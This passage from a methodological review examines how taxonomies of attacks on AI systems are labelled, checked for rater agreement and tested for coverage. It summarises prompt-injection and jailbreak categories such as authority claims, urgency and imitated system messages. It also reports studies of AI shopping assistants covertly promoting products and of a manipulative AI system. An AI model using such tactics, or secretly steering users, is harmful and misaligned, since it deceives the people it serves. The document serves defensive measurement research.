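Of the groups discussed here, only Miah and colleagues report agreement between two people on the tactics themselves. Two trained graduate students labelled 200 conversations, some of them cut off part-way. The average Jaccard similarity between their sets of cues (the number of cues both chose divided by the number either chose) was .71. This measure does not correct for chance. Also, 75 of the conversations were harmless. If both students found no cues in any of those, and the study scored each empty pair as perfect agreement,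 the average for the other 125 would be only about .54. Separate figures for each cue would be more useful, because a high average can hide a cue that raters cannot apply consistently.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that labelled the training data, agreed with the two students about as well as they agreed with each other (.74 and .69). The cues also appeared roughly where they should have. For instance, attack programs that rewrite a request after a refusal produced more of the cue for exploiting refusals. This is some evidence that the labels identify the cues they name, at least in conversations between machines.

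### Lists for benchmarks and security

Maple and colleagues, writing for the industry consortium MLCommons, label each of their twelve attack methods once, and every prompt made with that method gets the same label. This avoids most disagreement between raters because they have only twelve methods to label. The approach would not work for customers' messages, which don't come with a record of how someone made them.

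*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) presents PIAtlas, a taxonomy of prompt injection, which it defines as text that overrides the instructions an AI system has received from its user or the business running it. The attacker may type the text or plant it in a document that the system will read. The definition excludes some jailbreaks but includes attempts to make a shop's AI system break the shop's own rules.

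This taxonomy groups tactics by which part of a message an attacker changes while keeping the request the same. Its six classes are the instruction itself, its apparent source, how readable the text is to a filter, the reason to comply, the situation in which the model is supposed to be acting, and the form of the answer. The classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 subtypes.

Persuasion has its own class, "social engineering", which covers messages that give a claim about the speaker or the real world as a reason to comply. Its seven techniques are authority claims; emotional appeals; urgency and threats; pretexts; commitment; social proof; and argument and obligation. The definition closely matches the distinction between persuasion and disguise that follows from Cialdini and Goldstein's account of compliance. Grouping urgency with threats is less helpful, because a customer in a hurry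 has little in common with one making threats.

The boundary rules are the clearest in any of these lists. Claiming authority in ordinary prose counts as social engineering, but formatting text to look like a system message counts as imitating a trusted source. Users who claim a role for themselves are using social engineering, while those who give the model a role are changing the situation. Under these rules, the regional manager's claim gets one label, whether or not it is true. Raters can apply the tests without guessing at intentions. They label the shortest stretch of text that carries out a tactic, so one message can have several labels, each supported by different words.

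The evidence that raters agree is weaker than the labelling rules themselves. A language model labelled 8,663 attacks, and Damianakis then labelled 300 of them without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels matched closely, with F-scores of .97 for classes and .92 for techniques. An F-score falls when labels are missed or wrongly added, and 1 is a perfect match. But the only human rater had helped to write the taxonomy, and the most common labels affect the score most. A second person who had only the written rules would provide a better test.

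Damianakis and Psounis also compared PIAtlas with 44 earlier schemes, including lists from NIST and the security organisations MITRE and OWASP. All 1,488 categories in those schemes fit into PIAtlas's six classes. This is weak evidence of coverage, because every injection contains an instruction, and a text that fits no other class goes into "instruction manipulation" by default. A better measure would be how many real messages clearly fit one of the seven social engineering techniques.

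To test the taxonomy's structure, a program grouped attacks by similarity without seeing their labels. It was instructed to focus on how each text was built rather than on what the attacker wanted. The agreement between these groups and the taxonomy was about halfway between chance and a perfect match. Unlike the old factor analyses, which compared people, this test compared messages. It doesn't show that AI systems respond in similar ways to attacks in the same class.

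### How the lists compare

The lists' counts are not comparable because their sources and units differ so much. Giarrusso and colleagues could give one angry conversation a single label for persuasion, while Damianakis and Psounis could give it half a dozen.

| List | Source of the categories | Level of detail | What receives a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Linguistics | 5 levels, with subtypes | A message |
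| Zeng and colleagues | Social science | 40 techniques under 15 headings | A message |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Earlier lists, revised using students' attacks | 7 families on three levels | A conversation |
| Maple and colleagues | Known jailbreaks | 4 families, 8 categories, 17 mechanisms | An attack method |
| Miah and colleagues | Theories of influence and published attacks | 11 cues in 4 families | The conversation up to each user message |
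| Damianakis and Psounis | An account of how models handle instructions, checked against known attacks | 6 classes, 34 techniques, 131 subtypes | The words that carry a technique |

The next table applies the five tests. "Success rates only" means a study reports how often each kind of attack worked, without checking whether the categories improve predictions for new cases.

| List | Clear boundaries | Sound structure | Rater agreement | Coverage | Predictive value |
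|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Failed: some techniques sit on two levels without a rule | Not reported | Not reported for techniques | Argued from theory, not tested | Success rates only |
| Zeng and colleagues | Failed: overlaps, and labels that depend on honesty | Failed in places, such as reciprocity | Not reported | Not reported | Success rates only |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Failed: authority fits two families | Not reported | Not reported | Not tested on new conversations | Unclear: detection rose, but with no harmless cases |
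| Maple and colleagues | Has written rules; no test reported | Not reported | Not reported for attack labels | Not tested on users' conversations | Success rates only |
| Miah and colleagues | Partly passed: written rules, some of which depend on intent | Not reported | Partly passed: .71, not corrected for chance | Not tested on attacks by real users | Unclear: the cues are one part of a larger defence |
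| Damianakis and Psounis | Mostly passed: written rules that need only the text | Partly passed: groups match halfway | Partly passed: one author against a model | Guaranteed for classes, untested for techniques | Not reported |

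## Measuring agreement between raters

Only two of the six lists of tactics used against AI systems had a figure for rater agreement on the tactics themselves, and one of those figures compared an author with a language model. This is a serious gap because every count of tactics depends on someone's labels. If two careful people with the same codebook would label the same chats differently, a finding that customers plead more often than they threaten may only reflect the labeller's habits.

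*Achieving Reliability*, a textbook chapter on coding language, treats agreement mainly as a test of whether researchers have defined their categories clearly enough for other people to use. It also warns that outsiders may be unable to judge some things, such as whether a speaker is deliberately lying. Better training can't fix that, which is another reason to define tactics without referring to the speaker's honesty.

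### Training, testing and revising

Suppose a shop wants to count the tactics in its refund chats. It trains two raters on a few practice messages, and the trainer explains only what is in the codebook, because people who use it later won't hear any extra tips. The raters label the same sample independently, without knowing what the shop hopes to find. The shop calculates their agreement before they discuss their disagreements and help revise the codebook.

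The raters test the revised codebook on new messages, since they would remember the "right" answers to the old ones. *Achieving Reliability* expects this to take two to four rounds. For the last round, it recommends using a rater who had no part in developing the scheme and a sample of at least 10% of the data. The sample should include every kind of conversation, because definitions that work for refund disputes may fail for discount requests.

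Raters can agree much more after a discussion than before it. In *Why should i comply?*, a study of why shops obey or ignore age limits on alcohol, the kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) for one set of codes rose from .76 to .93 after long discussion and several changes to the codebook. People who use the codebook later will not have heard that discussion, so the higher figure is a fair estimate of how well they will agree only if it came from raters working independently on new answers.

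Revising a coding scheme can also fail to improve agreement. For *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts*, four coders sorted people's descriptions of how they handle conflicts such as resisting a temptation. Kappas in the first round ranged from .48 to .62. The coders discussed the problems, refined the scheme and tested it on 150 new descriptions, where kappa was .47. After another revision it was .60, and they stopped there. The drop may have been due to chance variation in the sample, but the coders might have missed it if they had tested the revised scheme on the old descriptions.

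### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

Imagine that raters A and B each read 200 messages and mark those that claim authority.

| | B marks it | B doesn't mark it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks it | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| A doesn't mark it | 10 | 170 | 180 |
| Total | 22 | 178 | 200 |

Percentage agreement is the number of matching decisions divided by the number of decisions:

(12 + 170) / 200 = 91%

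Much of this agreement could have come about by chance. A marked 10% of the messages and B marked 11%. If each had scattered those marks at random, both would have marked the same message .10 × .11 = 1.1% of the time, and both would have left it unmarked .90 × .89 = 80.1% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 81.2%. Cohen's kappa compares the improvement over chance with the greatest improvement possible:

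κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (.910 − .812) / (1 − .812) = .52

Here Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. There is no uniform standard for a good score, but *Achieving Reliability* sets a target of .80 and accepts .75 for difficult schemes. By that target, these raters need a better definition of authority, despite agreeing on 91% of the messages.

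Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

α = 1 − Do / De

where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. In the example, A and B disagreed on 18 of 200 messages, so Do is .09. To find De, put all 400 of their decisions in one pool, which contains 42 marks and 358 non-marks. Two decisions drawn at random from the pool will differ with probability 2 × 42 × 358 / (400 × 399), or about .188. Alpha is therefore 1 − .09 / .188, or .52, the same as kappa to two decimal places.

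Kappa and alpha give different values when raters use the categories at different rates. *Achieving Reliability* gives an example in which two raters agree on 46 of 100 cases. When their disagreements go equally in all directions, kappa and alpha are both .19. When the disagreements all go one way, so that the raters use the categories at quite different rates, kappa rises to .26 and alpha stays at .19, although the raters still agree on the same 46 cases. This could easily happen with tactics, for example if one rater chooses "other" whenever they are unsure and their colleague never does.

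Alpha works for any number of raters and for ordered ratings as well as categories. Fleiss' kappa is a common choice when three or more raters assign each message to one category, and different messages can have different raters. The choice between these two measures seldom matters much. *Do Not Force Agreement* (Feng and Zhao, 2016) reports that they give almost the same result for two raters, unordered categories and more than 20 cases. If a message can carry several labels, the simplest approach is to treat each tactic as a separate yes-or-no question and calculate agreement for each.

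### Rare tactics and the dispute over chance

The raters in the example had a low kappa mainly because authority claims were rare. If both had marked 91 messages, both had left another 91 unmarked, and they had still disagreed on 18, agreement would still be 91%. But kappa would be .82, because chance agreement would be only 50%.

Researchers disagree about whether Krippendorff's alpha is at fault when it is low despite high percentage agreement. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, proposed alpha as the standard measure. Krippendorff argues that data with little variation give little evidence of reliability, whatever the percentage agreement. Feng and Zhao object that alpha's estimate of chance agreement is highest for the easiest tasks, when people have least need to guess. They blame this estimate for the "paradox" of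 high agreement with low alpha, and defend percentage agreement as a reasonable measure for easy tasks.

They also defend a coefficient by the statistician Kilem Gwet, which researchers often choose when most labels fall in one category. Gwet assumed that raters guess only on hard cases, and that there are few hard cases when nearly everything falls in one category. For two raters and a yes-or-no label, his coefficient AC1 uses the same formula as kappa, but with a different estimate of chance:

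Pe = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of messages that the raters mark. In the example π is .105, so chance agreement is only 18.8% and AC1 is .89. The same 200 pairs of labels therefore look poor or excellent depending on the coefficient.

Feng and Zhao have a point, since a rater who leaves "Where is my parcel?" unmarked isn't guessing. But AC1 has a worse problem when the aim is to find a rare tactic. Suppose B had left all 200 messages unmarked without reading them.

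| Case | Both mark | Only one marks | Neither marks | Percentage agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 12 | 18 | 170 | 91% | .52 | .89 |
| B marks nothing | 0 | 20 | 180 | 90% | 0 | .89 |
| Common tactic | 91 | 18 | 91 | 91% | .82 | .82 |

B has now missed every authority claim that A found, yet percentage agreement hardly changes and AC1 stays the same to two decimal places. Only kappa shows the difference. A safety team that wants to know whether raters can recognise an authority claim should therefore not rely on percentage agreement or AC1 alone.

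Publishing the four counts for each tactic is safest. They show that at least one of A and B marked 30 messages and that both marked only 12 of those, or 40%. This figure is easy to understand and doesn't depend on assumptions about how raters guess. The counts also show how much evidence there is. If a tactic appears in 1% of messages, a sample of 200 will contain about two examples, too few for any coefficient to be informative. A team can add messages that seem likely to contain the tactic, but kappa will then describe the enriched sample and will probably be lower in ordinary chats.

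#### Two coefficients for the same ratings

The choice of coefficient made a large difference in *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, May 2026). The study put 363 adversarial requests to four AI models in English and Mexican Spanish, with and without images. Nine native speakers of each language rated how harmful the replies were from 1 to 5. Across all 52,272 ratings, Gwet's AC2, a version of his coefficient for ordered ratings, was .974, while Krippendorff's alpha was .533.

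Ford and colleagues attribute the low alpha to the large number of harmless replies "rather than genuine disagreement". About three quarters of the ratings were 1, the lowest score, but the raters agreed only 70.7% of the time in English and 73.7% in Spanish. If those figures refer to identical ratings, more than a quarter of the comparisons involved some disagreement. About 72% of the English ratings were 1, and two people who each chose 1 at random 72% of the time would both choose it about 52% of the time.

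Part of the gap may come from how each coefficient treats small disagreements. The AC2 calculation used quadratic weights, which count ratings one step apart on a five-point scale as 94% agreement. This treats the difference between "not at all" and "mildly" harmful as minor, even though the researchers counted any rating above 1 as a successful attack. The AC2 figures for English (.908) and Spanish (.916) are also both below the overall figure, which is puzzling because a combined figure would normally fall between them.

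### Agreement on where a unit begins and ends

All these calculations assume that the raters labelled the same units. If they also choose where each unit begins and ends, they can disagree about that before they disagree about any label. Harold Guetzkow proposed a check for this in 1950. It divides the difference between two raters' numbers of units by the sum of those numbers:

U = (O1 − O2) / (O1 + O2)

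If one rater finds 52 units and the other finds 48, U is 4 / 100, or .04. A U of 0 means that both raters found the same number of units.

Raters can find the same number of units but divide the text differently, as Krippendorff (2014) points out in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*. When the customer claims to manage a partner firm, claims prior approval and pleads that their job is at risk, one rater might treat the two claims as one unit and the plea as another. A second rater might treat the claim about the firm as one unit and combine the rest. Both have found two units, so U is 0, but none of their units match.

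Krippendorff offers a version of alpha that compares where raters place units in the text. It counts as disagreement any text that only one rater included in a unit, and any overlapping text that the raters labelled differently. It ignores text that neither rater selected, so long passages without tactics can't inflate the score. Researchers can calculate it with and without the labels. In his invented example, alpha is .488 with the labels treated as unordered categories and .515 without them. Most of the disagreement there comes from finding the units, so rewriting the category definitions would help little.

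Damianakis and Psounis's rule is to label the shortest stretch of text that carries out a tactic, so it requires checking whether raters mark the same stretches. Using whole turns as units avoids this check because the software has already divided the chat into turns. But raters then have to notice every tactic in a turn without having marked the words that contain it.

In the communication study *Reliability in Coding Social Interaction*, two trained coders scored ten videotaped interviews. The study reported their agreement on units, on the whole scheme, and on each category separately. Agreement was good for units and excellent for the whole scheme, but only acceptable for the two major categories. Overall agreement can therefore be higher than agreement on the categories a reader cares about.

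### Agreement in studies of human influence

Agreement figures for the classic compliance-gaining lists are hard to find, partly because much of the research didn't need raters. Researchers using the selection procedure write each message to fit a category, so they never find out whether anyone else would give it the same label. Raters are needed only when participants write their own messages or talk to each other.

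The available figures vary widely. In *Dynamic influences on cooperation in a social dilemma*, four people, including three research assistants who didn't know the hypotheses, coded the messages players sent while deciding whether to cooperate. Kappas ranged from .74 to .81, close to the usual standard. The researchers then reduced roughly 13,000 messages to 8,433 codes and used only three broad groups for most of their analysis: tactics that encouraged cooperation, discouraged it, or did neither.

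Muir and colleagues reported agreement of .97 for seven strategies, but this figure may reflect only the totals for each category. Petrova and colleagues used a list of 41 categories and obtained much lower agreement, with kappas from .38 to .54. Smith and colleagues agreed well on users' replies to a manipulative AI system, but only moderately on the system's own tactics.

List length can't explain the difference in reliability between Smith and colleagues' two lists, which had 16 and 17 labels. Open resistance may be easier to recognise than manipulation, which works better when people don't notice it. A fair test of whether shorter lists are more reliable would have the same raters apply a short list and a long one to the same messages.

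### Forty techniques in AI replies

In April 2026, *Spontaneous Persuasion* reported agreement figures for Zeng and colleagues' list of 40 techniques, which had been published without any. Two experts labelled 53 texts, which were replies from AI systems rather than attempts to get round a safeguard. The micro-averaged kappa was high, at .847, but the macro-averaged kappa was only .597.

A macro average is the mean of the kappas for the separate techniques, so a rare technique counts as much as a common one. A micro average is normally a single kappa calculated from all the yes-or-no decisions pooled together. Common techniques then have much more influence, and raters also get credit for knowing which techniques are common. Suppose one technique appears in 90% of replies and another in 10%, and two raters know this but assign both labels at random at those rates. They will agree 82% of the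 time on each technique, which is the rate expected by chance, so both kappas and the macro average will be 0. When the decisions are pooled, half the labels are "yes", so chance agreement is only 50% and the micro average is .64.

The macro figure is therefore the better guide to whether raters can recognise a typical technique on the list, and at .597 it is well below the usual standard. The study's finding that models rely heavily on logical appeals, which appeared in 68.9% of their turns, is more reliable than its results for rare techniques, such as the finding that only humans made threats.

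It is also unclear whether .597 measures independent agreement. According to the paper, the experts labelled the replies independently, then met and resolved their disagreements, "which resulted in" the two kappas. Read literally, this means the kappas were calculated after the meeting. But if the experts had resolved every disagreement, both kappas would be 1. Either some disagreements remained, or the kappas were calculated before the meeting and the sentence is badly worded. If they were calculated afterwards, the experts' independent agreement was probably lower still. The same question applies to the kappas of .906 and .912 for 65 Reddit comments, which were labelled using a similar process.

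The researchers then used the experts' labels to choose an LLM annotator for thousands of conversations. They tried 18 combinations of three models, two prompts and three randomness settings. The best of 18 will usually look somewhat better on the sample used to choose it than on new data, so the chosen combination needs a separate test. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the five models under study, so it labelled its own replies as well as those of the other four.

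With 40 labels, even a low error rate per label can cause many turns without persuasion to be labeled as persuasive. The annotator found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 AI turns. If it wrongly assigned each label to 2% of turns, and these errors were independent, about 55% of turns with no persuasion would receive at least one label. It found persuasion in only 63.4% of the human comments, so it didn't label everything. But the claim that nearly every AI reply contains persuasion depends on the false-alarm rate, which kappa doesn't measure.

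### Labels for tactics and labels for outcomes

AI safety researchers have put more effort into checking labels for outcomes, such as whether a reply was harmful, than into checking labels for tactics. For the MLCommons benchmark of October 2026, Maple and colleagues had nine people judge the same 40 responses. Reliability was .88 for the final judgement of whether a response broke the safety standard. That judgement follows from two scores with lower reliability, .54 for whether the response treated harmful behaviour as acceptable and .63 for whether it gave practical help.

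This can happen because many disagreements over individual scores don't change the overall verdict. Reviewers score each part 0, 1 or 2, and in most hazard categories a response breaks the standard if either score is 2. If one reviewer gives a response 0 for acceptance and another gives it 1, they can still agree that it is safe. If both give it 2 for practical help, they agree that it breaks the standard, whatever they score it for acceptance.

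Grouping tactics into strategies can have the same effect. Raters who can't tell a logical appeal from an evidence-based one may still agree that a message appeals to reason. The same labels could then support a reliable report on strategies but not on tactics. Grouping doesn't help when two easily confused tactics belong to different strategies, as with Muir and colleagues' "emotional plea" and "seek sympathy". A team should therefore report agreement at the level where it draws conclusions.

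Maple and colleagues recommend keeping the separate scores because they reveal disagreements that the final judgement hides. They had one person label the remaining 819 of the 859 responses used to calibrate the automated judge. The .88 is a reason to trust that person's final judgements, though it comes from only 40 responses. The lower figures are a reason to be cautious about the separate scores.

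Agreement on outcomes is not evidence of agreement on tactics. Ford and colleagues collected tens of thousands of harm ratings, but their tactic labels came from the people who wrote the requests, who each chose from six options such as role-play and "strategic framing/persuasion". The writers knew what they were trying to do, but another reader might label the same request differently. Ford and colleagues conclude that some tactics work less well in Spanish than in English, and this conclusion depends on the tactic labels as much as on the harm ratings.

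### Language models as annotators

People can't label every message in a large collection, so researchers increasingly use language models. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) made one of the more careful comparisons with human raters in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They studied AI shopping assistants that secretly promoted certain e-books, and listed six tactics for making a book sound better and five for making one sound worse. Two researchers developed the list over several rounds, using new conversations each time, then independently labelled a held-out sample of 75 book descriptions, with an average kappa of .87. Both had helped to develop the categories, so an outsider might have agreed less closely.

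Three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled the same descriptions with the full codebook. Their average kappa with each other was .71. The researchers then counted a tactic as present only if all three models marked it, and compared this consensus with the labels that both people had assigned, which gave an average kappa of .88. The consensus could match people better than the models matched each other because it excluded labels that only one or two models had assigned.

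The averages hide large differences between tactics.

| Tactic | Kappa between the two people | Average kappa between models | Kappa between the models' consensus and the people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praising a book more than the catalogue justifies | 1.00 | .86 | .87 |
| Adding caveats that put the reader off | .82 | .86 | .79 |
| Describing a book flatly, with no reason to read it | .67 | .69 | .71 |
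| Making negative claims about a book's reception that nobody can check | .74 | .56 | .79 |
| Making positive claims that the catalogue disproves | 1.00 | .56 | 1.00 |

Excessive praise is the clearest example of models agreeing with each other but not with people. The published figures imply that all three models applied this label to the same 16 descriptions. The two people, who agreed with each other on every description, applied it to only 13 of those and rejected the other three. They had written the label's definition, though they could still have been wrong.

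The reverse was true of positive claims that were false. The models often disagreed with each other about these, but their consensus matched the people's perfectly. That match is weak evidence of agreement, because the figures imply that the people found only one or two such claims in the whole sample. Similarly, the kappa of .79 for negative claims that nobody can check is based on three examples, of which the models found two. If they had missed one more, kappa would have been about .49.

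No rater marked a false negative claim in any description, so kappa was undefined for that tactic. Salvi and colleagues nevertheless recorded an alpha of 1.00 because the raters agreed on every description. Including this value raised the models' average alpha from .71 to .74. The researchers kept the category and advised readers to treat its frequency with caution. This is sensible because the sample doesn't show whether people or models would recognise a false negative claim.

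#### Agreement and accuracy

Models may agree because they make the same mistakes, since they are trained on much of the same text and, in a study like this one, given the same instructions. Suppose a customer writes, "My manager will be cross with me if I don't sort this out." This is a plea, but three models might all label it a claim of authority because it mentions a manager. Agreement between three runs of one model is even weaker evidence that a label is correct, because a model tends to repeat its own errors.

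The value of a unanimous vote depends on how independent the raters' errors are. If each of three models wrongly marks 10% of ordinary messages and their errors are independent, all three will wrongly mark only one ordinary message in a thousand. If they always make the same errors, all three will wrongly mark 10% of ordinary messages, so together they are no better than one model, even though they agree more often than models with independent errors.

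People can share mistakes too, especially if they trained together, but a team can bring in a new rater who has read only the codebook and whose misunderstandings are more likely to differ from the other raters'. To validate an LLM annotator, the team should have people label a sample independently and settle their disagreements, then compare the model's labels with the agreed ones. It should choose the model and prompt using one sample and report the errors on another, including, for each tactic, how many of the agreed labels the model missed and how many it added.

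False positives matter most for rare tactics. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages contain a claim of authority, and a model finds 45 of them but also wrongly labels 38 (4%) of the other 950. Its total of 83 would overestimate how often the tactic appears by two thirds, even though the model was right about more than 95% of the messages.

Error rates measured on one sample may not apply to another. Maple and colleagues checked the automated judge for their MLCommons benchmark against responses labelled by people, and found that it passed 16.4% of harmful responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe responses as harmful. With those error rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of any large collection, even if every response were safe. Yet across the benchmark it flagged only 18.65% of responses under attack and 11.08% of responses to plain requests, so the error rates can't hold for the benchmark's responses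 as a whole. The labelled responses came from different prompts and a different group of AI systems, and were perhaps harder to judge. Similarly, a shop that checks its annotator on angry refund disputes would need to check it again before using it on ordinary enquiries.

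## Testing whether a taxonomy covers what users do

If a codebook has no category for something users often do, the results can be misleading even when raters apply it accurately. Only a coverage test can reveal this gap. Researchers sometimes rely instead on a test that looks similar but measures something else.

### Writing messages and classifying them

Boster reported that writers found a suitable message for all 16 of Marwell and Schmitt's tactics in 11 new situations. Each writer started from a tactic, but testing coverage means starting from messages and checking whether a tactic fits each one.

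A list can pass either test and fail the other. A list with only promises and threats would pass the writers' test, because people can make both in almost any situation, but it wouldn't cover pleas. A list made for one shop might cover everything the shop's customers say and still fail the writers' test if it included "claims that a colleague has approved the refund", which nobody could use in an argument about homework.

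Benchmark designers use "coverage" differently. When Maple and colleagues report "category-level coverage", they mean only that their benchmark includes at least one attack from every category on their own list.

### Running a coverage test

A team first has to decide which cases to include. For the shop, the population might be every message a customer sent in May after the assistant declined a request. That would leave out customers who got what they wanted at the first attempt, so the shop might add a random sample of other messages. The team should decide this before anyone reads the messages, or it could quietly redefine the population to exclude cases that don't fit the taxonomy.

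The team then freezes the codebook and draws a random held-out sample of conversations that nobody used to write or revise it. Raters need three separate labels for messages that match no tactic: one for messages that contain no attempt to gain compliance, one for messages they can't interpret, and one for attempts the codebook doesn't cover, which alone make up the residual category.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) shows why a coverage test needs separate labels for small talk and unlisted tactics. It used a language model to label sentences from three persuasion scenarios with the headings of Zeng and colleagues' list, plus a "non-strategy" label for greetings, chit-chat and the like. The model applied "non-strategy" to 52.1% of the sentences in a scenario about donations and 31.3% in one about hotels. If all of those sentences were small talk, the figures don't count against the list.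 But the scheme had no label for unlisted tactics, so any such tactic would have been labelled "non-strategy" or put under the nearest heading.

Suppose the shop's raters read 1,000 messages and find 700 with no persuasion attempt, 270 attempts that fit a listed tactic, 20 attempts that fit none, and 10 messages they can't interpret. The taxonomy covers 270 of the 290 clear attempts, or 93%. If the 10 unclear messages are all unlisted attempts, coverage is 90%. Dividing the 20 misfits by all 1,000 messages would give a misfit rate of only 2%, mostly because 700 of them contain no attempt.

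The contents of the residual category matter as much as its size. The 20 messages that fit no category might all use the same new tactic, which would call for a new category. They might instead use familiar tactics that the taxonomy defines too narrowly, or be disguised text that belongs in a technical taxonomy. If they are unrelated, they may not justify any change. One customer could also have written most of them, so the team should report the number of customers as well as messages.

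#### Categories that absorb the misfits

A residual category can be small because raters put awkward cases in a broad catch-all category instead. Such categories are usually less obvious than one called "tries to persuade". In *Guarding the Guardrails*, the family for assigned roles, fiction and harmless-sounding contexts accounted for 51% of the conversations. The students may have used these approaches that often, but a family that broad could also contain tactics that deserve their own category.

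One way to test coverage is to have raters write a short description of what the user does before they choose a label. Someone else then sorts the descriptions in the largest category into groups. If this produces several unrelated groups, the category is too broad to be evidence of good coverage.

A team can also test coverage by removing a known category. If it deletes pleas from the codebook and gives the shortened version to new raters, they should put pleas in the residual category. If they put half of them under urgency or debt instead, they may be misplacing a similar share of the tactics that nobody has thought of yet.

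#### A test on new conversations

*Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025) reports one of the few real coverage tests of a taxonomy of user behaviour. It classifies what people ask chatbots to do, such as summarising a document or making small talk, rather than how people overcome a refusal. The researchers built the taxonomy from 899 public conversations, then tested it on 294 new ones drawn at random and classified all 1,247 user turns in them.

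This test is better evidence than a good fit to the original conversations would have been, but three things weaken it. One author did all the labelling. The taxonomy has a category for uninterpretable turns, so even a turn that made no sense counted as classified. And Shelby and colleagues report finding nothing new at the two upper levels, which have six and 14 entries, but do not say whether the test added anything to the 57 types of request at the lowest level, which corresponds to tactics.

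### Estimating what a sample missed

A sample can contain no examples that fall outside the taxonomy even when some exist, and a search can miss tactics that people use. Three simple calculations roughly quantify these problems. Each addresses a different question and depends on assumptions that a team has to check separately.

#### No misfits in 500 cases

If 500 randomly drawn attempts all fit the taxonomy, the 95% upper bound on the share of attempts that don't fit is about 0.6%. If the true share is p, the chance of drawing none of them is (1 − p)^500, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. The usual shortcut for this bound is 3/n, where n is the number of attempts sampled. Among a million attempts, 0.6% would still be 6,000.

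Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, a question that also applies here. If raters recognise only half of the misfits, the upper bound doubles to 1.2%. Deleting a known category, as described above, gives a rough estimate of the share they recognise.

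The cases also have to be independent. Messages from one conversation tend to resemble each other, so 500 messages from 100 conversations may provide little more information than 100 independent cases, which would raise the bound to about 3%. For the same reason, the perfect result in Shelby and colleagues' test supports an upper bound of about 1% of conversations (3/294), and the 0.24% bound from counting turns would be too low.

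#### Twelve tactics that appear once

For the next calculation, raters name every tactic they see, whether or not it is in the taxonomy. Suppose they read 1,000 messages with one tactic each, and 12 tactics appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next message will show a tactic absent from the sample is

12 / 1,000 = 1.2%

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes the estimate as the fraction of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. This works because any one of the 1,000 messages can be treated as the next to arrive, and its tactic would be missing from the other 999 only if it were one of the 12 that appear exactly once.

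The result is a share of future messages, not a number of tactics. The 1.2% could come from a dozen tactics that each appear once in 1,000 messages, or 120 that each appear once in 10,000. The taxonomy may also include tactics that are absent from the sample. If nine of the 12 were already in the taxonomy, the same reasoning would give only 0.3% for tactics missing from both.

The estimate assumes that the messages are independent and that the next one comes from the same mix of users. It also depends on how finely raters divide tactics. A rater who treats a sick child and a broken-down car as different tactics will record more one-offs than one who calls both "emergency". According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimate's average squared error for n messages is about 0.61/n in the worst case. For 1,000 messages, that is an error of about 2.5 percentage points,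 twice the estimate. The error should usually be smaller, but another sample could easily have contained seven one-offs or 17.

#### Two searches that overlap

Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, estimates how many tactics exist. Suppose one team reads chat logs and finds 30 tactics, while another interviews staff who handle complaints and finds 24, of which 18 are also on the first team's list. The second team found 60% of the first team's tactics. If it also found 60% of all tactics, its 24 imply a total of

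30 × 24 / 18 = 40

The teams have found 36 tactics between them, so about four would remain to be found. A standard correction for small numbers gives an estimated total of 39.8, and the usual 95% interval extends to about 45.

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists four conditions for the method: the two sources must be independent, researchers must match their entries correctly, every case must have the same chance of appearing in a given source, and the population must not change. Tactics fit all four conditions poorly. For example, both teams will notice urgency, and both may miss a subtler tactic. This positive dependence makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If another 20 tactics occurred only in languages that neither team could read, the calculation would still give 40 when the true total was 60.

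A capture-recapture estimate can be wrong without any sign of it in the result. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used the method to count the actions of AI agents from incomplete logs, in experiments where the true number was known. When losses fell evenly, the 95% intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time. When the simulated losses were a fifth higher for actions that one of the three records could never show, that share fell to 18.7%, although the intervals were barely wider. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, which let researchers check for some kinds of dependence. Theodoro's estimates already used three, so using three sources does not guarantee a reliable interval.

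Tactics are especially hard to match because they have no identity numbers, so the teams have to decide, for instance, whether "cites an earlier agent" and "claims prior approval" are the same. Wrongly keeping three shared tactics apart lowers the overlap to 15 and raises the estimate to 48, while wrongly merging three pairs raises the overlap to 21 and lowers the estimate to about 34. In one of Theodoro's settings, matching actions by what they did instead of by an exact identifier reduced the share of successful intervals from about 95% to 40%.

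A small overlap between what two searches find is a good reason to keep looking, but a large overlap is weaker evidence that the search is complete, because both searches may have missed the same tactics.

### Where the conversations come from

These calculations apply only to the population sampled, so a taxonomy that covers nearly everything contestants try may still miss what angry customers do.

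| Source | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Shows what people do when the outcome matters to them | Attempts may be rare, and privacy rules restrict access |
| Red-team exercises, where people test a system's safeguards | Supply deliberate and unusual attempts | Testers have no refund to lose, and many chats contain no attempt |
| Competitions | Supply many attempts at the same goals | The rules, time limit and goals influence which tactics people use |
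| Simulated users | Supply unlimited conversations without exposing anyone's private messages | May omit real behaviour and add behaviour of their own |

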